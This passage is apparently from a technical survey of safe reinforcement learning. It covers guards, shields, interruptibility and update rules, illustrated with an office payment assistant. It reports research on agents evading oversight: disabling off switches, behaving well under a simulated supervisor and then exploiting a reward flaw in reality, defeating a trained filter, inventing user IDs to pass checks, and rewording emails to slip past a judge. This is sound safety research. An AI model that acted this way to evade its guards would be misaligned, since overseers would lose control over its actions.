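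A language model with fixed weights is a fixed policy in this sense, so the remark applies to its safety. Its proposals still depend on what it can infer from the transcript. If the transcript does not reveal something that the guard's decisions depend on, the model can plan badly even though nobody is training it.

### The daily limit as hidden state

The guard allows a 50-dollar payment if the agent has already spent 40 dollars, but blocks it if the agent has spent 60. An agent that can't see this total can't tell the two situations apart.

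This can easily happen in practice. Suppose the assistant starts a new run after lunch with an empty transcript. It spent either 40 or 60 dollars in the morning's run, with equal probability. Two approved invoices are waiting, 50 dollars for the florist and 30 for the baker. The guard ends the run at the first forbidden payment, and the reward is the number of dollars paid that afternoon.

| Choice | 40 spent | 60 spent | Average |
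|---|---|---|---|
| Florist first | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Baker first | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Best choice, knowing the total | 50 | 30 | 40 |

A learning agent that can't see the total does best by paying the baker every time, which earns 30 dollars. It would value paying the florist at 25 dollars, which is wrong in both situations, and more training wouldn't correct the error.

If the guard reports the block and lets the run continue, the agent can try the florist first and pay the baker if the guard refuses, which earns 40 on average. The agent can infer from a refusal that more than 50 dollars are gone, which makes up for the missing state. This strategy works only because a failed attempt carries no penalty.

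### Shielding under partial observability

If the agent could see everything in the office except the total, its task would still be a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and convergence proofs for ordinary MDPs would not apply.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) covers environments that neither the agent nor the shield can fully observe. Their software tracks the belief support, which is the set of all states the environment could be in given the actions and observations so far. After each step, the new set contains every state that the action could have led to from the old set and that fits the new observation. This update requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe from every belief support that might follow.

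If the office guard could determine only that the total was either 40 or 60 dollars, it would have to block the florist's payment in both cases. A real budget guard has the exact total, so only the agent is uncertain. This is safer, and it is easier to fix because the guard can send the agent the total.

Carr and colleagues tested the benefit of passing such information on. Their state estimator gives the agent the belief support as an extra observation, and they could switch it on or off independently of the shield. They ran five learning algorithms on six grid tasks. The estimator alone couldn't ensure safety, because it describes where the agent might be but not what its next action might cause. But it helped even agents that already had a shield. In a maze with hidden traps, a shielded agent using the REINFORCE algorithm needed about 2,000 episodes to make sense of its observations, but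 learned much faster when it also received the belief support.

Giving the agent information about the belief support comes close to a direct test of showing it the shield's state, since the shield's decisions depend on the history only through the belief support. Although this information helped, DQN and a variant of it still struggled to find the best policy, possibly because they had too little data to use it.

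The same experiments show a limit of giving the agent only a list of permitted actions, since the agent gains no experience of actions outside the list. Without a shield, REINFORCE broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, averaged over the tasks, and with the shield on throughout, it never did. Violations came to 1,867 when the researchers removed the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes, and to 27 when they phased it out gradually.

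In later work, one purpose of the shield is to inform the learner. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to limit the size of the belief support, which keeps the computation manageable. The sub-shields also give the learner information about features of the environment, which is valuable when rewards are rare.

### What the transcript has to contain

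A language model has an advantage over a learner that sees only the current state, because the model's input includes the history. If the transcript lists every payment that went through, the model can recompute the guard's total by adding up those payments and leaving out blocked proposals.

The total of an assistant's payments, when calculated from the transcript, will be wrong if the transcript shows overridden proposals as executed. Suppose the assistant has paid 40 dollars, and a reviewer then changes the amount of the next payment. If the transcript still shows the proposed amount, the total will be off by the difference between the proposed and edited amounts.

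| Reviewer's edit | Transcript | Total the model computes | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cut to 20 | `pay(florist, 20)` → `done` | 60 | 60 |
| 70 cut to 20 | `pay(florist, 70)` → `done` | 110 | 60 |
| 20 raised to 50 | `pay(florist, 20)` → `done` | 60 | 90 |

The first row gives the right total but records the reviewer's choice as the model's own, which may cause other problems. In the second, the model concludes that the budget is exhausted and leaves the baker unpaid, although 40 dollars remain. In the third, the model proposes to pay the baker 30 dollars, and the guard blocks the payment, although it looked safe.

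Two histories are equivalent if the guard would treat every possible series of later proposals the same way after either one. Under the daily limit, for example, two payments of 30 dollars are equivalent to one of 60. The record only needs to tell the agent which class of equivalent histories its own belongs to, and for the daily limit this is a single number, the total spent that day. That number and the environment's state together form the state of the product MDP, so knowing more about the past can't improve the agent's choice. If the record contained less, two histories that are not equivalent would produce the same transcript, and the agent couldn't predict whether some later proposal would succeed or fail. This is harmless only if the difference never affects the reward.

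The minimum record therefore consists of three things:

1. the true effects of all executed actions, whoever chose them;
2. the guard's current state, or enough information to compute it;
3. the rule.

The convergence argument doesn't require the third, the shield's rule, because a learner can discover by trial and error what the shield permits. A model with fixed weights can find this out only during the current run, so the developer has to write the rule down. The second, the amount already spent, may need its own line in the transcript, such as `60 of 100 spent`, if earlier runs or other agents draw on the same budget, or if software shortens long transcripts.

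The fact of an override is not on this list, because a perfect planner with such a record would know which payments the guard will stop, and a blocked proposal changes neither the environment nor the total. But real models do propose forbidden payments. If the software silently removes the proposal and asks again, the model receives exactly the same transcript as before. At temperature 0, it will normally keep making the same proposal. At higher temperatures, if each attempt is forbidden with probability p, the guard will block p/(1 − p) proposals on average before one passes, which is nine if p is 0.9. Adding one line to report that the payment did not go through changes the model's input and may lead it to choose differently.

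Ray's enforcement theorem deliberately leaves out whether the agent can see a block, whether it tries again and what it remembers. Where these factors affect later proposals, he uses a larger model whose state includes the agent's memory, the environment and the guard's state. For a language model agent, most of that memory is the transcript.

### What current products show the model

Agent toolkits usually notify the model when a call is denied, but may not when a call is rewritten. Anthropic tells developers who use its toolkit to explain each denial, because Claude reads the message and may change its approach. For calls that a user approves with changes, Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* stated in May 2026 that Claude "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything". In its example, the developer's code changes shell commands to use a different folder. By contrast, LangChain's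 default, described earlier, is to send the model a note about the edit.

Letta and Qoder offer similar controls in their toolkits, where a denial can carry a message and an approval can return edited arguments. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes how a reviewer can attach comments when approving an agent's plan, so the agent can receive an explanation even without a refusal.

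How much the model learns from a denial depends on the message the developer writes. Qoder's sample message states only that the user denied the operation. One of Anthropic's examples gives a reason, that the user doesn't want to delete files, and suggests a permitted action by asking whether Claude could compress them into an archive instead.

The guard's reason for a decision may also go to someone other than the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude sees the reason if the guard denies a call, but the user sees it if the guard allows the call or asks for permission, according to a lesson on the course site egghead.

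Claude Code can also make a silent rewrite visible. In its auto mode, a server reviews the calls that Claude proposes. If a developer's guard changes a call after this review, the server hasn't reviewed the version that would run. According to Anthropic's reference manual, Claude Code can then deny the changed call. In some kinds of session, the denial includes text that lets Claude propose the changed version itself. If Claude repeats it exactly, the guard can still deny it or refer it to the user, but can't rewrite it again. This is meant to ensure that the server has reviewed whatever runs, but it also means that when the repeated call runs, the proposed, executed and recorded actions are the same.

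### Should the guard give its reasons?

A reason helps the agent choose the right remedy. If the florist's payment lacks approval, the assistant should ask the manager, and if it exceeds the daily limit, the assistant should wait until tomorrow. The assistant can't tell from a bare refusal which of these to do. In egghead's lesson, the guard blocks a shell command and provides the one to use instead, and Claude immediately switches to it. That is a single demonstration, but the result is consistent with Sankar and colleagues' tests, in which agents recovered from a denial more often when the message identified the broken rule and included a hint.

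Telling the agent the rules in advance may help more. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 1,024 tasks that test agents' safety and resistance to attacks. With a guard alone, 28.1% of runs ended unsafely, and the agent completed 26.8% of its tasks. When the researchers added a fixed set of written safety principles, procedures and permissions, task success rose to 43.8%, while the unsafe share hardly changed, at 28.4%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the additions also changed how the system applied the guard's verdicts.

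The case for withholding the reasons for a block is that they may show the agent how to get around the guard. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes measurements on a customer-service benchmark in which models invented user IDs to pass authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a guard had blocked the direct one. A message such as "valid user ID required" could encourage a model to invent an ID. But the survey doesn't compare blocks with and without reasons, and a model can also look for another route after a block without a reason.

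Disclosing a shield to the agent does not reduce safety if the shield's assumptions hold. If disclosure makes a rule easier to evade, the rule or its coverage has a gap, and keeping the rule secret is a weak way to close it.

Some wordings of a forbidden email will get past a judge, and telling the agent which phrase raised the alarm, or how far the score was above the threshold, makes them easier to find. Ray's bound for judges under attack assumes the attacker already knows the scoring function and the threshold, so a judge that meets the bound doesn't depend on secrecy. Few judges have a verified margin of that kind, and keeping scores private is a sensible precaution for the rest.

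It offers limited protection, though, because the agent can also reword the email until one version passes. If the judge misses each new version with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of seven versions passes is about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). A cap on retries limits these attempts. The guard can still name the general rule, such as "no private data in outside emails", which an honest agent needs in order to write an acceptable version.

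Some reasons for an override are confidential. Suppose the guard blocks the florist's payment because the firm suspects her of fraud. If the guard's message states this reason, the suspicion enters the transcript, and the assistant may repeat it when it writes to her about the delay. The message "Payment on hold, ask the manager" gives the assistant its next step without revealing the suspicion.

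## What a learner becomes when its actions are modified

An agent that keeps learning while a guard is in place can also learn from the guard's overrides. If the guard blocks every unapproved payment, the office assistant might learn to request approval first, learn to hide payments from the guard, or learn nothing. Which of these happens depends largely on which equation its learning algorithm solves.

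*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outside work matters more. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns it nothing. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, which its designers never wanted. Their interventions have in effect changed the task. Orseau and Armstrong look for learners that treat interruptions as external to the task and act as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

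### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this problem. A modified-action MDP is a tuple (S, A, P_S, P_A, r, γ). It is an ordinary MDP, with P_S as the transition probabilities, plus one new part. P_A(b | π, s) is the probability that b is the executed action in state s if the agent has policy π. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy. The empirical policy is the behaviour that results once the guard has acted:

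π̇(b | s) = P_A(b | π, s).

Without a guard, the two policies are the same. If a guard replaces proposal a with action b with probability σ(b | s, a), then

P_A(b | π, s) = Σ π(a | s) σ(b | s, a),

where the sum runs over all proposals a. But P_A may also depend on the whole policy. It can describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation first, or one who inspects a neural network's internal activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look harmless. Langlois and Everitt also use it to describe faulty robot hardware and damage that an agent does to itself.

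In Alshiekh and colleagues' product MDP, the learner records the action it proposed, and the guard's behavior is part of the environment. In a modified-action MDP, the learner records the executed action, so if the assistant proposes `pay` and the guard runs `request_approval` instead, the learner updates its estimate of `request_approval`.

### Four objectives

In an ordinary MDP, several equations lead to the best policy, so it hardly matters which one an algorithm solves. Langlois and Everitt show that the equations lead to different policies when a guard modifies the agent's actions.

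Suppose the assistant has just read the florist's invoice and has no approval yet. As before, the only reward is 1 for paying an invoice, and γ is 0.9. The guard blocks `pay` until the manager approves, and the manager approves every request immediately. A block counts as executing an action that does nothing. Assume for now that the learner knows what an unapproved payment would earn, perhaps because the guard let a few through early in training.

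The most direct objective is reward maximisation:

π = the policy that maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] with the guard in place.

By definition, this yields the best policy for the guarded environment. Evolution strategies search for that policy by trying many variations of a policy and moving towards those that received the most reward. In the office example, such a learner requests approval and then pays the invoice, which has a value of 0.9 measured from when it has read the invoice.

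The second objective, Bellman optimality, uses a function Q(s, a), the return from executing a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

The learner's action values satisfy Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P_S(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), and its policy π(s) chooses the action a with the highest Q(s, a).

P_A doesn't appear in either line. These are the equations of the MDP without a guard, so their solution is the best policy for an unguarded agent, which completes the proof. Q-learning, the basis of DQN, optimizes this objective. In the office example, executing `pay` immediately is worth 1 and executing `request_approval` is worth 0.9. The learner therefore keeps proposing `pay`, and it earns nothing because the guard blocks it each time.

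The other two objectives evaluate the agent's current policy instead of the best possible one. In an unguarded MDP, the next action a′ simply comes from π. With a guard, it could come from either the virtual or the empirical policy. The virtual policy value takes it from the virtual one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P_S(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where π again picks the action with the highest Q. P_A is absent here too. A standard result, the policy improvement theorem, states that a policy that always picks the best action according to its own values is optimal. So this objective also yields the best unguarded policy, and the assistant again proposes `pay` forever. The matching algorithm is Virtual Sarsa, a variant of the classic on-policy algorithm Sarsa.

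The empirical policy value replaces π(a′ | s′) with P_A(a′ | π, s′):

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P_S(s′ | s, a) Σ P_A(a′ | π, s′) Q(s′, a′).

For any fixed π, this is the ordinary value equation of the empirical policy, so Q correctly gives the return from executing a now and letting the guard intervene from the next step on. But the learner still picks the action with the highest Q, so it accounts for later overrides but ignores the current one. Ordinary Sarsa works this way, and Langlois and Everitt call it Empirical Sarsa. In the office, `pay` still has the highest value once the assistant has read the invoice. One step earlier, the value of reading the invoice is 0 because it includes the block that will follow, so the assistant has no reason to open it.

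The three algorithms that use Q are nearly identical. After each step, they move Q(s, a) a little towards r + γQ(s′, a′). Q-learning uses the action a′ with the highest value in s′, Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from π, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the guard let happen. Langlois and Everitt prove that each converges to the solution of its equations if a solution exists, the learning rates shrink suitably, and every action occurs infinitely often in every state. To converge, the two Sarsa variants must also gradually stop exploring.

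### Equations without a solution

The empirical equations don't always have a solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, an agent in a single state can stop with a reward of 2, stop with a reward of −2, or take a reward of 1 and choose again. The guard intervenes only if the policy continues with probability 1, and it then makes the agent stop with a reward of −2.

No policy can be the best choice according to its own values here. Suppose the policy continues with probability α < 1 and otherwise stops with 2. With γ = 0.9, the value x of continuing satisfies

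x = 1 + 0.9((1 − α) · 2 + αx), so x = 2 + 0.8/(1 − 0.9α).

This is more than 2, so the policy should always continue, which contradicts α < 1. But if α = 1, the guard intervenes at the next step and continuing is worth 1 + 0.9 · (−2) = −0.8, so the policy should stop and receive 2. Empirical Sarsa therefore has no solution to converge to.

This guard inspects the whole policy, which few guards can do. A simpler guard that replaces every attempt to continue with the −2 option causes a milder problem. The only solution is then to continue with probability 2/9, which makes both choices look equally good. That policy earns 1.11 on average, less than the 2 it would earn by stopping immediately.

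### Two ways to avoid overrides

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner can increase its reward by avoiding overrides. It can steer the environment into states where the guard interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from a supervisor. They call the tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. The learner can also avoid triggering the guard at the current step, by choosing a different action or by giving its policy a structure that looks harmless to an inspector. They call this tendency an adversarial policy incentive.

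They find these incentives with influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision. A learner has a reason to respond to the guard only if two paths lead from P_A to the same reward, one that passes through the learner's choice of policy and one that doesn't. If the paths first meet before the path through the policy has reached a state, the diagram allows a policy incentive. If they first meet at a state or later, it allows a state incentive.

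| Objective | Algorithm | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa on-policy. The table contradicts this explanation, because evolution strategies and both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, yet each responds to a guard differently. Virtual Sarsa ignores the guard as completely as Q-learning does. An algorithm's response depends on whether the guard's effect enters the quantity that the algorithm optimises.

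*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions the reliability of such diagrams and lists Langlois and Everitt's paper among their applications. Its example is a recommender system rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. The same diagram fits two ways of building that model, but the system adapts to how its recommendations change people's opinions under only one of them. The paper proposes adding nodes that show how each variable comes about. This criticism is a reason for caution about the labels in the table, but it doesn't affect the proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, because anyone can check without a diagram that P_A is missing from their equations.

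### A supervisor, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the objectives lead to different behaviour. The agent first chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort. Completing earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting earns 1 and 3, and aborting earns −3 in either. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

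Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column shows each policy's average reward under these rules.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
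| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until the stakes are high enough. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor catches them every time, which reveals the flaw in the reward.

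Langlois and Everitt also used two grids that Leike and colleagues had designed. In the first, the agent has to cross a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the run. It can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. In the second, the agent can pick up whisky on its way to a pot of gold. The whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt made this grid smaller and biased the random actions away from the gold, so that drinking would still be a disadvantage.

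Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No algorithm did the right thing in both grids, because an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's interruptions also ignores the effects of drinking. Virtual Sarsa's results were less stable than the others, and some of its runs alternated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

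A designer can get both right by choosing which action the learner records. If, after drinking the whisky, the learner records the action it proposed rather than the one executed, the whisky's effects become part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends solely on the agent's choice in the current state. When Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, an extension of DQN, it ignored the off switch, as the theory predicts, but only after they changed its code to learn from the executed action. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button.

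In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, three actions earn 1, 0 and −1, and the guard favours actions to which the policy gives low probability. The evolution strategy learned to put 65% of its probability on the worst action, so the guard usually chose the best one. It earned 0.55 on average. The algorithms that use Q always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, did worse, at −0.54. Its behaviour matches none of the four objectives, and Langlois and Everitt do not explain it. This limits what we can predict about language models from their results, since developers usually train these models with policy gradients.

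Policy incentives also occur outside such small examples. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017), an agent learned to defeat a trained filter.

### What the learner has to try

The result for Q-learning generalises an earlier theorem. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with a fixed policy π_INT:

INT(π)(a | s) = θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a | s).

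I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, for every I and every interruption policy π_INT, there is a way to raise θ towards 1 that still lets the learner's own policy π become optimal for the task without interruptions. If the interruptions then stopped, the agent would collect almost as much reward from that point on as the best possible policy.

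Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. In their counterexample for Sarsa, the discount factor γ is 0.5. The agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by moving to a second state, where interruptions force an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. Their repaired version, Safe Sarsa, uses the same update as Virtual Sarsa. They also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

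All these results require the learner to keep trying every action in every state. If the guard always intervenes in some state, the learner never observes what its own choice would have earned there. θ can therefore approach 1 only slowly, a limitation that *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also points out. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail to take effect after a million steps. A smaller c lowers this share, but never to zero.

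A shield can't follow such a schedule, because it would have to let forbidden actions through. Q-learning behind a strict shield may therefore never learn the policy that would be best without the shield. If the assistant has never executed an unapproved payment, its estimate for that action stays at its initial value. If that value is 0, `request_approval` soon looks better, and the assistant asks the manager. If it is 5, the assistant keeps proposing `pay`, and no experience will correct the estimate. A neural network would probably base its estimate on similar actions. Since approved payments earn 1, it might well overestimate the forbidden ones.

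### The costs of ignoring the guard

A learner that ignores overrides has no incentive to disable or deceive the guard. Its policy also doesn't depend on the guard's rules, so the firm can change the daily limit without retraining the learner. But it has no incentive to keep the guard working either. If the button that disables the off switch lay on the shortest route to the goal, a Q-learning agent would press it on the way.

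One drawback is that the agent keeps proposing forbidden actions. In the limit, a learner that ignores its guard ends up with the same policy as one that never had a guard. Experiments that add a guard to a finished policy therefore give an idea of how such a learner would behave. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports such an experiment with a drone that had to fly a figure eight within limits on its position, speed and angle. The guard was a safety filter, which corrects each control signal as little as possible. The experiment compared a policy trained without the filter with one trained with it. The policy trained with the filter started each run from a safe position and lost reward for every correction.

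On a real drone, the first policy scored 264 out of 375 with the filter on, and the second scored up to 316. In simulation, the first policy also steered much more jerkily, because it kept trying to exceed the limits and the filter kept correcting it. But a policy that trained without the filter and lost reward for exceeding the limits scored 312 on the real drone. The learner needs some way to learn the rule, but it doesn't have to learn it from overrides.

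The agent also plans as if its forbidden actions would succeed, which can cause harm as well as waste time. Suppose the guard stops all the assistant's runs at five o'clock. An assistant that ignores this may cancel the office's fire insurance at five minutes to five, planning to buy the new policy next, and leave the office uninsured when the guard stops it. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge the problem. They want the agent to prepare its current tasks for interruptions it can expect, such as a shutdown at two every morning, and they suspect that this requires a completely different solution.

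Finally, the agent is unsafe once the guard is gone. If the reward doesn't penalize unapproved payments, an assistant that has ignored its guard will make them as soon as someone switches the guard off. Training with the guard doesn't necessarily prevent this. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter in simulation, every policy broke the limits. One policy trained with the filter and only a small penalty for corrections could also no longer fly the course, and its score fell from 213 to 11 out of 250. With a penalty 100 times as large, the average score stayed at 211, but the policy still broke the limits. The policy trained without the filter scored higher when it was removed, 222 instead of 200, because it could now fly outside the limits.

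### Learning to work with the guard

The alternative is to treat the guard as part of the environment, as in the product MDP. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a perfect safety filter, which, like the tank's shield, overrides no more than safety requires. The paper proves that the best policy for this combined environment, running behind the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. It can't earn more, because the filter makes every policy safe, and it can earn as much, because the filter leaves safe policies unchanged. In simulated driving tasks, a filter checked each action by simulating what would follow. It prevented all violations during training, and the learner earned at least as much reward as one without a filter.

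The office assistant also does better this way. A blocked `pay` only wastes a step, so proposing it without approval is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Requesting approval is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks first. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes the same effect in robots. When a policy trains with the filter it will later use, it learns to "cooperate with the filter" and choose strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

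By Langlois and Everitt's definitions, an assistant that asks for approval so that the guard will let it pay is following an adversarial state incentive. It steers the environment into a state where the guard interferes less, which is what the firm wants. Disabling the guard counts as the same kind of incentive. Whether adapting to a guard is harmful depends on which ways of avoiding overrides are open to the agent. If a shield's premises hold, the agent can avoid overrides only by proposing permitted actions, so adapting to the shield is harmless as far as the rule is concerned. If the guard is a judge, the agent can also avoid overrides by wording a forbidden email so that the judge misses it, so a weaker guard gives more reason to use a learner that ignores overrides.

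It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is indifferent to interruptions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the off-switch grid without telling them the goal or the rules. Like Leike and colleagues, they scored the models on the runs without an interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, about the highest possible, as an agent indifferent to the off switch would. However, its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". GPT-4.1-mini scored −46. Each step costs one point and a run lasts at most 50 steps, so it probably failed to reach the goal in most runs, which doesn't show that it resisted interruption.

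## Which action the training update should credit

Suppose the office assistant proposes `pay(florist, 70)` without approval, and the guard executes `request_approval(florist, 70)` instead. The manager agrees, the assistant pays, and the run receives a reward of 1. It is then unclear whether the training update should make `pay` more likely, because the assistant chose it, or `request_approval`, because it led to the reward.

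### Two rewards for a rejected proposal

Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action with the reward that followed it. For the rejected proposal, they describe two options. The learner can penalize the proposal, so that it learns to avoid the action without ever breaking the rule. Or it can give the proposal the same reward as its replacement, so that `pay` gets credit for the result of `request_approval`.

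The shield has to stay on after training, whether unsafe proposals receive the reward of their replacements or a penalty. If they receive the replacements' reward, an optimal policy may well propose unsafe actions, as in the product MDP. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the final policy makes none.

Alshiekh and colleagues compared these options in two small grids, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. It also had to avoid another moving agent in one grid and limit its time on bombs in the other. The robot proposed either one action or three ranked actions. If all three were unsafe, it could make four updates in one step, one for each rejected proposal and one for the executed action.

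In the larger grid, only the shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Robots that proposed one action at a time or received penalties learned worse paths. In the smaller grid, a shielded robot with both rankings and penalties reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded robot with large penalties didn't. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why penalties did harm in the larger grid. In principle, penalties shouldn't change which path is best, since a robot on the best safe path triggers no overrides and so receives no penalties. They may have made the robot explore less.

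These robots used Q-learning. It can learn the value of `request_approval` from a step where the guard chose it, because the manager's answer doesn't depend on who made the request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends that the critic, the part of a learner that estimates values, learn from the executed action. Developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and need a different rule.

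### The policy gradient behind a guard

A policy gradient method changes the policy's weights θ in the direction that increases the expected return. Let hₜ be the transcript at step t, aₜ the proposed action, bₜ the executed action and sₜ the state, including anything the guard remembers. As before, σ gives the guard's choice and P the environment's response. The probability of a whole run is

p(run) = p(s₀) · Π π(aₜ | hₜ) σ(bₜ | sₜ, aₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, bₜ),

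where the product runs over all steps. The guarded return J is the average of the run's return G over all possible runs. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, its gradient is the average of G ∇log p(run). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms with π depend on θ. Therefore

∇J = E[G · Σ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ)].

The formula no longer contains the guard or the environment, so the update can be computed from only the proposals, the transcripts the model had read when it made them, and the returns. Crediting proposals is therefore unbiased, meaning the average update over many runs is the true gradient of the guarded return.

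The derivation assumes that the policy's weights affect the guard only through the proposals. A supervisor who inspects the weights directly would add another term. The derivation holds even if the learner can't see the guard's state, although a transcript that hides this state limits how good the policy can become.

In practice, algorithms subtract a baseline B, often the average return, from G to reduce noise. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all proposals always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(a | h) zero.

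If the algorithm instead uses ∇log π(bₜ | hₜ), as if the policy had chosen the executed action, the update is biased because bₜ comes from the empirical policy π̇, not from π. Using ∇log π̇(bₜ | hₜ) would be correct, but it requires the probability of every proposal that the guard would have turned into bₜ.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies guards that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Such guards generally have no formula for π̇. The paper's update rule, which draws on *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020), multiplies the value of the executed action by the gradient for the proposed one, and is unbiased. The textbook's advice is compatible with this rule, because the critic can learn from executed actions while the policy update credits proposed ones.

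### A worked example

Suppose the assistant proposes `pay` with probability 0.6, and `request_approval` and `halt` with probability 0.2 each. The guard replaces an unapproved `pay` with `request_approval`. Requesting approval leads to a return of 1 and halting leads to a return of 0, so the average return with the guard is 0.8.

Suppose each action has an adjustable score, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for action x's score is then π(x)(R(x) − J), where R(x) is the return after the agent proposes x. For `pay`, this is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12. The table compares this rule with the alternatives.

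| What the update credits | `pay` | `request_approval` | `halt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, with the replacement's return | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Proposal, with a return of −1 for `pay` | −0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Executed action, baseline 0 | −0.48 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Executed action, baseline 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Executed action, baseline 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

The first rule reinforces the forbidden payment most. This gradient is correct for an assistant that will always have the guard, because proposing `pay` works as well as asking for approval, and the assistant proposes `pay` three times as often.

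The penalty reverses the sign of the gradient for `pay`. It also makes halting more likely at first, although halting achieves nothing, because a return of 0 is now better than the average return of −0.4. A milder penalty may take longer to work. If the algorithm subtracts c from the replacement's return of 1, the gradient for `pay` is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4c). This is positive when c is below 0.5, so the assistant initially proposes more forbidden payments, and it proposes fewer only once it has largely stopped halting.

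When the update credits executed actions, its result depends on the baseline, though it should not. Compared with the correct gradient, this rule shifts a weight of 0.6 × (1 − B) from the proposal's score to the replacement's score, where 0.6 is the share of steps that were overridden and 1 − B is the return on those steps minus the baseline.

If the return is below the baseline, the update makes the credited action less likely. Suppose the guard responds to a forbidden payment with `halt`, and the run earns 0 against a baseline of 0.8. An algorithm that credits `halt` then makes halting less likely and every other action more likely, including the payment that caused the override.

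This bias may also explain why REINFORCE matched none of the four objectives in Langlois and Everitt's test, since their learners recorded the executed action.

### Experiments with different update rules

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested four ways of recording a step in which a guard overrode the agent's proposed action. The learner stored the proposed action with the executed action's reward, the proposed action with that reward reduced by a penalty, the executed action with its own reward, or both the second and third records. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated drone. They ran five algorithms ten times each, with guards that either replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones or projected them onto the closest safe one.

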